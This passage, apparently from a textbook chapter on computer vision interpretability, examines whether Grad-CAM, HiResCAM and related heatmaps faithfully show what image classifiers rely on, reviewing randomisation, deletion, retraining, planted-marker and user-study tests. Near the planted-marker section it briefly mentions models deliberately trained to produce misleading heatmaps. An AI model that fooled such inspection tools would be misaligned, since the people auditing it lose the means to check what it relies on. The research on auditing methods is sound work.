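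The guarantee fails even for HiResCAM in a standard VGG network, which has three fully connected layers. The later layers contain ReLUs, so a derivative describes only the effect of small changes. An activation could produce the whole score and still have a derivative of zero, as in the flat function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to criticize plain gradients. Draelos and Carin recommend choosing an architecture that meets the guarantee's conditions when a wrong explanation could do harm. HiResCAM still offers a weaker guarantee in any network. It leaves a cell blank if the score can't depend on that cell, because the derivative is zero.

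Switching methods often changes little. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) compared explanation methods on ImageNet classifiers, most of which end in global average pooling. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both overlapped the objects' bounding boxes by 38.76%. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which classifies program files converted to images, also reports negligible differences but predicts larger ones at intermediate layers.

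The difference is easy to measure in face recognition networks, which usually flatten their feature maps. Zhang and Günther deleted the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and tracked how recognition accuracy fell. For people wearing glasses, with the deepest network, the area under the accuracy curve was 72.62 for Grad-CAM and 60.44 for a version that multiplies entry by entry. A lower area is better because it means the heatmap ranked the important pixels higher. The entry-by-entry version did better on all three networks and in all eight test conditions, though in one condition the deletion scores were almost the same.

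### The less accurate map can look better

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. They modified a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer without pooling, so that HiResCAM was exact and they could measure how far Grad-CAM departed from it. The average distance between the maps ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. These distances have no natural scale, but the maps differed for every class.

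Crowd workers then compared 250 pairs of heatmaps without knowing which method had made each map. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's bigger in 14%. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM more focused on the sofa in 80% of answers and HiResCAM more focused in 13%. Grad-CAM's maps seemed more focused on the object in 18 of the 20 classes, all except buses and potted plants. They also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines, at 31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet.

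So the map that misidentified the places the network used was the more plausible one. Draelos and Carin's step-by-step examples suggest why. A feature map may cover most of a dog while the final layer relies on only part of it, and averaging the gradients makes the heatmap highlight the rest of the dog too.

Draelos and Carin show the same error in chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. Someone who had only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network, wrongly believing that it relied on areas outside the lungs.

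Other localisation results favour HiResCAM over Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured how concentrated a heatmap is on its target, with 1 meaning no better than an even spread. On brain scans with small tumours, Grad-CAM scored 1.65 and HiResCAM 2.02. A compromise that keeps only the strongest spatial patterns in the gradient scored 2.19, although it discards most of the gradient and HiResCAM discards none. Simplifying the gradient can evidently help a map localise its target, and averaging the gradient, as Grad-CAM does, can be defended on similar grounds when gradients are noisy. These scores don't measure whether a map is faithful to what the network used.

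### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Grad-CAM's maps do change when the network's weights are randomised, so they depend on the network. Whether they mark the right places is easier to test on a network with a region that is known to be irrelevant, which is what Taimeskhanov and colleagues built. They began with a theorem about an untrained network, consisting of one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights to zero for the lower half of the pooled maps and drew the remaining weights and the filter values at random, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

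$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\|m_{ij}\|_2 .$$

Here $h\times w$ is the size of the feature maps, $h'\times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $m_{ij}$ is the image patch that the filters cover at position $(i,j)$. The right-hand side is positive for any patch that isn't completely black. It doesn't depend on whether the patch is in the upper or lower half, so on average Grad-CAM highlights image content that has no connection to the output.

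In the proof, the positive value comes from the final ReLU. Each channel's weight is an average of random numbers and is as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum of the channels is symmetric around zero. The ReLU keeps only the positive side. Without it, the expected value would be zero in both halves. The theorem therefore partly describes what a ReLU does to noise, and an untrained network has learned nothing to explain. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point to theory in which some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but the network they trained is more convincing evidence.

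The network was a VGG-16 without its last pooling step, so its final feature maps form a 14 by 14 grid. In the first fully connected layer, the weights for the bottom nine rows of the grid were fixed at zero. Cells in the top five rows still draw on pixels some way below them, so only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no effect on the score. After training on ImageNet, the masked network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% for an unmasked version. (These numbers come from the paper's text; a figure caption reverses them.) The masked network still worked as a classifier, probably because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle.

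The test used two sets of 100 images, with one animal in the visible part of each image and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. Each image in the first set joins pieces of two photographs, and the image generator DALL·E 3 made those in the second. The score is the norm of the heatmap within the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) divided by the norm of the whole heatmap. A correct map would score 0.

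| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The values are percentages, but not of the image's area. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would score about 49, because the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM therefore put less weight on the strip than an even map would, but its score was still well above the correct value of zero. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class score, did worse than an even map. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients and were only slightly better than Grad-CAM, so replacing the gradient doesn't solve the problem as long as each channel has a single weight. Opti-CAM, which searches for the channel weights that maximise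 the score of the masked image, did worse. HiResCAM's zero follows from its weaker property, because the derivatives for the bottom nine rows are all zero. Its main proof doesn't apply here, since the network has three fully connected layers.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same error with a different test. They arranged four images in a square and passed each one through the convolutional layers separately. Each image had its own classification layers, so the score for the top left image could not depend on the other three. The bottom right image showed the same class as the top left one. Grad-CAM highlighted both, while LayerCAM, which doesn't average the gradients, left out the bottom right image. So did gradient times input, which amounts to HiResCAM when applied to the last convolutional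 layer.

One of the networks in that test was a ResNet. Grad-CAM's averaging normally causes no error in a ResNet, but using separate classification layers for different parts of the grid was enough to cause the error.

### What one cell of the feature map depends on

HiResCAM made the opposite error in the masked VGG network. It gave no attribution to the bottom nine rows of the grid, which cover 61% of the image after enlargement, although only the lowest 24% of the image had no influence on the score. Pixels in the 37% just above that could still change the score through cells higher in the grid.

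HiResCAM's proof applies to cells in a feature map, but a viewer sees a heatmap laid over pixels. Enlarging the map to fit the image treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. The area that can affect a cell, called its receptive field, is much larger. Counting back through the layers of VGG-16 shows that one cell in the last 14 by 14 grid can depend on a square 196 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide.

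Suppose $f$ measures something in the foreground, such as the shape of a gull, and $m$ measures a marker elsewhere in the image, such as a patch of lake. If the early layers combine the two at the foreground cell, its activation is

$$A_f=f+m.$$

Let $f=1$, $m=3$, and the final weight be 1, with all other cells zero. The score is 4, and HiResCAM attributes all of it to the foreground cell. CAM and Grad-CAM also highlight only that cell. Yet removing the marker would reduce the score from 4 to 1, and the score is equally sensitive to $m$ and $f$.

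This example meets every condition of HiResCAM's proof, and the map correctly shows that the score passed through the foreground cell. But it would be wrong to conclude that the evidence was in the foreground. On Waterbirds, the heatmap for such a network would neatly highlight the gull even though the network relied mostly on the lake, and this would look like proof that the network had learned the intended task.

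It is less clear how much real networks mix distant evidence in this way. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence within a receptive field often falls off quickly from the centre, following a bell curve, so most of it comes from a fraction of the area. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) found that features carry more local information than the size of their receptive fields suggests. Both findings make the enlarged heatmap more reasonable as a rough guide. But they describe how influence is usually spread, and a network that has learned a shortcut may depend strongly on something far from the centre.

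Zhang and Günther tested the assumption on newer and deeper networks. They gradually altered an image to push the activations of one cell in the last feature map to zero. The pixels that changed most show what the cell depends on. When a 101-layer ResNet was given a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a small part, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In the shallowest face recognition network they examined, cells mostly depended on the area beneath them, but in two deeper ones, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. The published evidence is a few example images, so it shows that the assumption can fail but not how often.

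*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) offers a partial fix by spreading each cell's value over the image in a bell curve that matches the cell's effective receptive field. The resulting map better shows how uncertain the location is. In the example with $f$ and $m$, however, it would assign values to pixels according to their distance from the foreground cell and would not show where the marker is.

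Attributions computed at the pixels take the early layers into account. In the example, gradient times input would correctly assign 1 to $f$ and 3 to $m$, provided that both are simple sums of pixel values. In real networks such maps are noisy, so Rao and colleagues blurred them. On VGG19, integrated gradients blurred with a window 257 pixels wide located the right image in a grid of four better than Grad-CAM, even though integrated gradients was applied to the whole network and Grad-CAM only to the last part. Blurring gradient times input also worked on VGG19, but not on networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations between layers. A blur that wide also removes much of the detail that pixel-level attributions were supposed to provide.

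## How the faithfulness of a heatmap is tested

Researchers test whether a heatmap is faithful by changing the network, the image or the training data in a known way and checking whether the heatmap fits the result.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

Guided backpropagation failed the weight test of Adebayo and colleagues because it kept outlining a bird after the network had lost everything it had learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same heatmaps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, those heatmaps can't explain how images relate to labels.

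Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Even when the network had been trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

Passing the weight-randomization test shows that a heatmap depends on what the network learned, but not that it highlights the parts of the image the network used. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass. Grad-CAM passed, yet with Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked VGG network, it highlighted the strip of the image that the network could not use.

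The test result also depends on how similarity between heatmaps is measured. With integrated gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation between the old and new maps reflected this resemblance when they ignored the signs of the values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced the resemblance to the factor $x_i-x'_i$, which multiplies the averaged gradient and does not depend on the weights. Leaving it out roughly halved the similarity. On text, the maps lost their resemblance with or without the factor.

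Another common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. It multiplies two factors. The first compares the average values of the two patches, and the second compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+C}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+C},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the patches and $C$ is a constant. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed. One likely reason is that two blank patches have an SSIM of exactly 1, and Grad-CAM's ReLU can leave much of a map blank.

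Noise has the opposite effect. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that two unrelated noise maps have a covariance near zero, which makes the second factor very small. They prove that, for fixed means and non-negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM, so pure noise gets the best possible score. The test therefore favours plain gradients, which resemble noise in deep ReLU networks.

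Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top down, because the early layers keep their learned weights. If those layers don't respond to a patch of still water, the later layers can't use it, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Their theorem considers two groups with the same number of activations, where every value in one is at least five times as large as any value in the other. The probability that the weaker group's total contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the stronger group is at most about 6%. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations around a randomised layer, so the class scores can stay close to the originals, in which case a faithful map should stay similar too.

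They came to these objections because two kinds of test disagreed. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it does worse than all three under randomisation. The blurring result doesn't quite show that guided backpropagation is faithful, because the method outlines the main object, which ImageNet classifiers usually need, and blurring removes outlines. A method could do well on such a test while depending very little on the particular network, which is why Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report a randomisation test alongside their other scores.

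The choice of images also affects the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that if a digit is the only thing in an image, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so correct maps for the two would look alike. They built tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It passed the test on these tasks as clearly as the plain gradient did.

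Their evidence is example maps from purpose-built tasks, and they didn't test Grad-CAM. A method that responds to the network only on some images is still risky for someone working with ordinary photographs, where guided backpropagation failed. Both papers accept that a heatmap has to change when the network changes. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass.

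### Deletion and insertion

Perturbation tests leave the network alone and change the image. In deletion, the tester removes pixels in the order in which the heatmap ranks them and records the class probability after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly. In insertion, the tester starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, write the two scores as areas under curves:

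$$\mathrm{Del}=\int_0^1 P\big(c\mid x_{\setminus f}\big)\,df,\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\int_0^1 P\big(c\mid x_{f}\big)\,df.$$

Here $x_{\setminus f}$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $f$ of pixels, and $x_f$ is the image with only that fraction. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

Suppose a network recognises a gull mainly by the lake behind it, and the image has four equal regions: lake, head, feet and sky. One heatmap ranks them in that order. A second ranks the head first, then the feet, the lake and the sky. The class probabilities might be:

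| Test and heatmap | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, lake first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, head first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Insertion, lake first | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, head first | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The area is the average height of the curve, with straight lines between the points. The heatmap that ranks the lake first scores better on both tests, although most viewers would find the other one more plausible. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two scores by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give 0.425 for the lake-first heatmap and −0.025 for the other.

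A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves, reports insertion scores of 0.932 for Grad-CAM and 0.925 for Grad-CAM++, only slightly higher than the 0.902 from inserting pixels in random order. Random order also scores high because leaves fill most of these images, so almost any selection of pixels contains some of the evidence.

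### Images the network has never seen

A deleted pixel still needs a value. If the tester paints the deleted pixels black, the resulting image is unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's output may then fall because the image is unusual rather than because evidence is missing.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the fill matters. Their network classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. It was a vision transformer, so they could also use attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the network's computation instead of painting over it. The deletion scores for three orders of removal were:

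| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the image | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's score is nearly the same in every column, while the random score varies widely. With black fill, the network lost confidence about equally fast whichever patches were filled first, so Grad-CAM seemed hardly better than chance, but it was clearly better with attention masking. The black fill in this experiment was darker than anything in the test scans, which probably made the effect worse.

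Grad-CAM also beat HiResCAM with all four fills, the reverse of what Zhang and Günther found on face recognition networks. HiResCAM's proof covers a convolutional layer followed by one fully connected layer, not this transformer. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may not hold for a more accurate one.

A standard CNN has no equivalent of attention masking, because a convolution needs a number at every position. Testers can blur the removed region, which looks more natural than filling it with zeros but may leave evidence behind. Jia and colleagues tried both methods on maps of defects on semiconductor wafers, where filling with zeros is a reasonable way to remove a defect because zero is the value of the empty background. With zeros, the deletion scores for Grad-CAM (lower is better) were 0.440 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid, 0.486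 on a ResNet and 0.544 on a DenseNet. With blurring, they were 0.700, 0.559 and 0.681. The Swin network went from best of the three to worst, although its heatmaps were the same.

### The correlation with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues used a simpler perturbation test in the original Grad-CAM paper. They covered one patch at a time, ranked the patches by the change in class score, and compared that ranking with the ranking by heatmap intensity. The average rank correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.254, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

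That correlation is weak. Its square is about 0.06, so one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. If the two quantities followed a joint normal distribution, the heatmap and the occlusion test would agree on which of two random patches matters more about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation supports the claim that Grad-CAM's highlights tend to fall on patches that matter, but it is too weak to justify using the heatmap to predict what covering a particular patch will do.

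Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion test. Covering a gull's beak has little effect if the network can recognize the bird from its feet, and the covering patch is itself an unnatural object. Grad-CAM's ReLU also sets many patches to zero, so they can't be ranked against each other. A low correlation therefore doesn't show how much of the error comes from the heatmap. But by the occlusion standard that Selvaraju and colleagues used here, Grad-CAM is only loosely faithful.

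### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which handles unnatural images by including them in the training data. The tester ranks the pixels of every image with one attribution method, replaces the top fraction with an uninformative value, and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has seen such images in training, a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information. ROAR repeats the training five times for each method and each fraction, so it requires a lot of compute.

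Retraining can give a very different result from deletion. Suppose the original network is right on 95% of images. Removing the lakes without retraining might lower its accuracy to 55%. A new network trained on images without lakes would learn to recognise the birds, and might reach 90%. The fall of only 5 points would make the lake-first heatmap look poor, although it correctly identified what the original network used. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges part of this problem by noting that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

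*GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas a person who suspects a shortcut wants to know about one particular network. ROAR's advantage over plain deletion is that it can separate the effect of missing information from the effect of a strange-looking image. A large fall in accuracy after retraining is good evidence that the removed pixels were informative, but a small fall is ambiguous.

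ROAR may also favor blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a retrained network kept its full accuracy until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation were removed. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, slightly ahead of the one the paper proposed, but smoothing the proposed method's maps closed the gap. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) then showed on three datasets that post-processing can often raise a ROAR score even when it uses neither the model nor the data, and so can't add information about how the network decides. They found that this happens because ROAR favors blurry masks, so Grad-CAM's good ROAR results may be partly due to its coarse grid.

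### Planting a marker

Researchers can also train a network so that they know what evidence it uses. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by the AI model Claude Sonnet 5, describes a small experiment of this kind, in which networks learned to tell cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10 photographs, with 300 training images per class. One network trained on the ordinary images, and another trained on a set in which every automobile image had a white square, 5 pixels wide, in the top left corner.

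The network trained with markers was right on 98.0% of marked test images but only 63.0% of clean ones. The ordinary network scored 83.5% and 86.5%. The marker was therefore a shortcut, and its exact position was known. Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the square:

| Network | Test images | Input gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | Marked | 0% | 0% |
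| Trained with markers | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with markers | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The results on marked images are strong evidence that Grad-CAM can find a small, local, visible shortcut. The 0% for the ordinary network rules out the possibility that a white square attracts the heatmap regardless of what the network has learned.

The 92% on clean images is harder to interpret. Birchfield thinks it makes Grad-CAM the more trustworthy detector, because Grad-CAM can reveal the network's dependence on that corner even when no marker is there. This would help someone who has only clean images and wants a hint about what to investigate.

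But if viewers read the map as showing where the evidence for a single prediction was, it would direct them to a corner with no marker. The map could still be right in another sense, since the score may be highly sensitive to what appears in that corner, or the network may treat the marker's absence as evidence for "cat". Covering the corner in the clean images and recording the change in score would help separate these possibilities, but the experiment doesn't include that check.

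Some of the hits may also be blank maps, which Grad-CAM produces when nothing supports the class. Birchfield doesn't explain how these were counted. When all values are equal, NumPy's usual function for finding the maximum returns the first position, which is the top left corner, so blank maps would count as hits if the test used this function. The chapter gives no result for the ordinary network on clean images, which would have helped to check for this.

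A saliency method that finds a planted marker may still miss other shortcuts, such as a lake that spreads over much of a photograph or overall colour, which has no location. It may also fail on other networks, since researchers have trained some models to produce misleading maps on purpose.

### How scores vary between networks and metrics

The same method can get very different scores on different networks. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) evaluated Grad-CAM on 90 saved versions of three CNNs, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. One of their measures was the correlation between the heatmap's values and the change in the prediction when they removed the corresponding features. For Grad-CAM, this correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three architectures. They report in the abstract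 that explanations became more faithful during training for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN, but they found this with CRAFT, a different method that explains predictions through learned concepts.

As VGG-16 and ResNet-50 became more accurate, their Grad-CAM maps covered smaller areas and reacted more strongly to small changes in the image. ConvNeXt's maps changed much less. The faithfulness correlation gave no evidence that maps become more trustworthy as they become more focused during training, although they can easily look that way.

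Göller and colleagues also ran several versions of the randomisation test. The similarity between Grad-CAM's original and randomised maps was always zero or close to it, which would normally be a perfect result. The team concluded, however, that these metrics are unsuited to Grad-CAM because of a known problem with noise in gradient-based methods. Adebayo and colleagues' SSIM comparison had placed Grad-CAM at the other extreme, next to the methods that fail.

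How a network is trained can matter as much as its architecture. In *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, Shahid and Mehboob (2026) trained a CNN to detect faked videos of faces. They scored its Grad-CAM maps by the area over the perturbation curve,

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}(f_0-f_k),$$

where $f_0$ is the probability of "fake" for the whole image and $f_k$ is the probability after replacing the top $10k\%$ of pixels with the average colour. The network was right on 97.31% of test images, and its maps passed a weight randomisation test. Yet its mean AOPC was only 0.0694, so the masking lowered the probability of "fake" by about 7 percentage points on average.

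They then trained the same architecture on data split between five simulated organisations, averaging the five sets of weights after each round. With a fairly even split, accuracy fell slightly to 96.68%, but the mean AOPC more than doubled to 0.1657. With a very uneven split, accuracy fell to 78.42% and the mean AOPC was −0.0104, which means that masking the highlighted pixels slightly raised the probability of "fake" on average.

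Shahid and Mehboob suggest that moderate averaging may lead the network to use more reliable cues. The scores aren't enough to show whether it does, because they also depend on how each network reacts to masked images. Five of the six kinds of video in the dataset were fakes, so a network might tend to predict "fake" for a plain grey image. The average score also included real videos, for which the probability of "fake" was usually already low and couldn't fall much further. Both effects would lower the AOPC even if the heatmaps were perfect.

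Jia and colleagues found that the ranking of methods can reverse between datasets. They compared Grad-CAM with RISE, which covers random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. For the ResNet on wafer maps, RISE had the better (lower) deletion score, 0.091 against Grad-CAM's 0.486. RISE removes pixels by setting them to zero, as the wafer test does, which may have helped it there. It still did worse on photographs of manufactured products, where it scored 0.886 and Grad-CAM 0.413.

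Two metrics can also disagree about the same network and image even when neither contains an error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for several common measures, including two that apply to a selected set of features. Sufficiency is the fall in the network's score when only those features remain, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those features are removed, and higher is better.

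The gull shows how they can conflict. Suppose its beak or its feet contribute 0.6 to the probability, with no extra gain from having both, and the lake adds 0.3. The whole image scores 0.9. One explanation selects the beak and another selects the lake:

| Selected feature | Score with it alone | Sufficiency | Score without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
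| Lake | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The beak scores higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the class score on its own. But the lake scores higher on comprehensiveness, because the feet can make up for a missing beak and nothing can make up for a missing lake. Insertion and deletion scores can conflict in the same way.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation should show about the network, and that this has to be decided by the intended use. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to saliency metrics and found that the metrics don't measure the same thing. An auditor who wants to know whether the network would still recognise the gull without the lake needs comprehensiveness or deletion. Sufficiency would be misleading here because it favours the beak, even though covering the beak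 wouldn't change the score at all.

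## What people can learn about a model from its heatmaps

The randomisation and perturbation tests can be run without human viewers, but people make heatmaps to look at them. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also tested their maps on people, with encouraging results.

### Early evidence from viewers

In their first experiment, Selvaraju et al. chose photographs with exactly two kinds of labelled object, made a map for one of the two, and asked 43 crowd workers which object the map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right about half the time, so guided backpropagation didn't help the workers, while Guided Grad-CAM put them 11 points above chance.

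In the second experiment, 54 workers compared maps of the same photograph from VGG-16 and AlexNet, a less accurate network, and judged which network was more reliable. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not tell the networks apart by their predictions. On a scale where 1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable and 2 meant clearly more reliable, the average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

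The workers favoured the better network whichever kind of map they saw. This is odd because guided backpropagation depends so little on what a network has learned. They may have responded to a visible difference between the two architectures' maps, such as sharpness, and an experiment with one pair of networks can't rule this out. Both experiments also used Guided Grad-CAM, so they are only indirect evidence about the plain heatmap.

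### The doctor and nurse classifier

In the paper's most persuasive example, Selvaraju and colleagues debugged a VGG-16 network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on held-out images from the same search engine but classified only 82% of the test images correctly. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women.

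A classifier that used only gender would have classified about 85.5% of those search results correctly, the average of the two figures. As with Waterbirds, testing on held-out images from the same source did not reveal the problem.

The researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It then classified 90% of a more balanced test set correctly. In the published examples, the new heatmaps highlighted a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves. The researchers had used the original heatmaps to decide how to change the data, and they kept the same loss. An attribution loss would have penalised the network for relying on faces.

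The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the network relied on gender than that the heatmaps were accurate. Adding more male nurses and female doctors would have helped any network with that bias, whatever its heatmaps showed. The heatmaps gave the researchers a reason to suspect the bias, which they could check by looking at the errors and counting the men and women in the training images.

### Where, but not what

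A highlighted face doesn't show which property of the face mattered. The network might have used hair length, make-up, a nurse's cap or a mix of cues that differ between men and women. Grad-CAM can't separate these because its last step adds up all the channels at each position into a single value.

Suppose two networks each have one channel for long hair and one for a nurse's cap. In a photograph of a long-haired nurse with a cap, both channels have an activation of 1 at the head and 0 elsewhere. The first network's weights for "nurse" are 2 for hair and 0 for the cap, and the second network's are 0 and 2. The CAM value at the head is the same for both:

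$$2\times 1+0\times 1 \;=\; 0\times 1+2\times 1 \;=\; 2.$$

The two heatmaps are identical, but when the nurse takes off the cap, the first network's evidence stays at 2 and the second's falls to 0. The first network should be trained on more images of short-haired nurses, and the second on more images of nurses without caps.

To tell such networks apart, one needs pairs of images that differ in one property, such as the same person with and without the cap. The misclassified female doctors and male nurses were a rough version of this test. These errors suggested that the network used gender or something correlated with it, possibly hair length.

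### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

The pattern in the heatmaps was easy to recognise because gender stereotypes about doctors and nurses are familiar. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, where people don't know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the shortcut's class.

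They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew about the possible shortcuts and others did not. The median answers were:

| Participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
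|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps lowered the median rating for the shortcut network by one point compared with predictions alone, to 3. That is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was undecided about a badly flawed network, and a warning about possible shortcuts didn't change that. Participants rejected the network only when they had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named in advance.

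The heatmaps also gave false alarms. When the researchers added the tag to images and tested networks that did not rely on it, four gradient methods still produced maps that resembled a map of the tag alone, with similarities between 0.41 and 0.81. Two unrelated images usually score close to zero on this measure. Grad-CAM, which was not among the four, may give fewer false alarms, since in Birchfield's planted-marker experiment it never highlighted the marker for a network that had not learned it.

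None of the methods reliably exposed the network's use of the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. A heatmap marks the region a network uses but not which property of that region it uses, so a highlighted background looks the same whether the network uses the scenery or the blur.

For visible shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues advise users to begin with a specific suspicion, then make heatmaps for the class associated with the suspected cue, using images that contain that cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful about unknown shortcuts and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect them. A good score would not show whether people notice the shortcut, which the user study measured.

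### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

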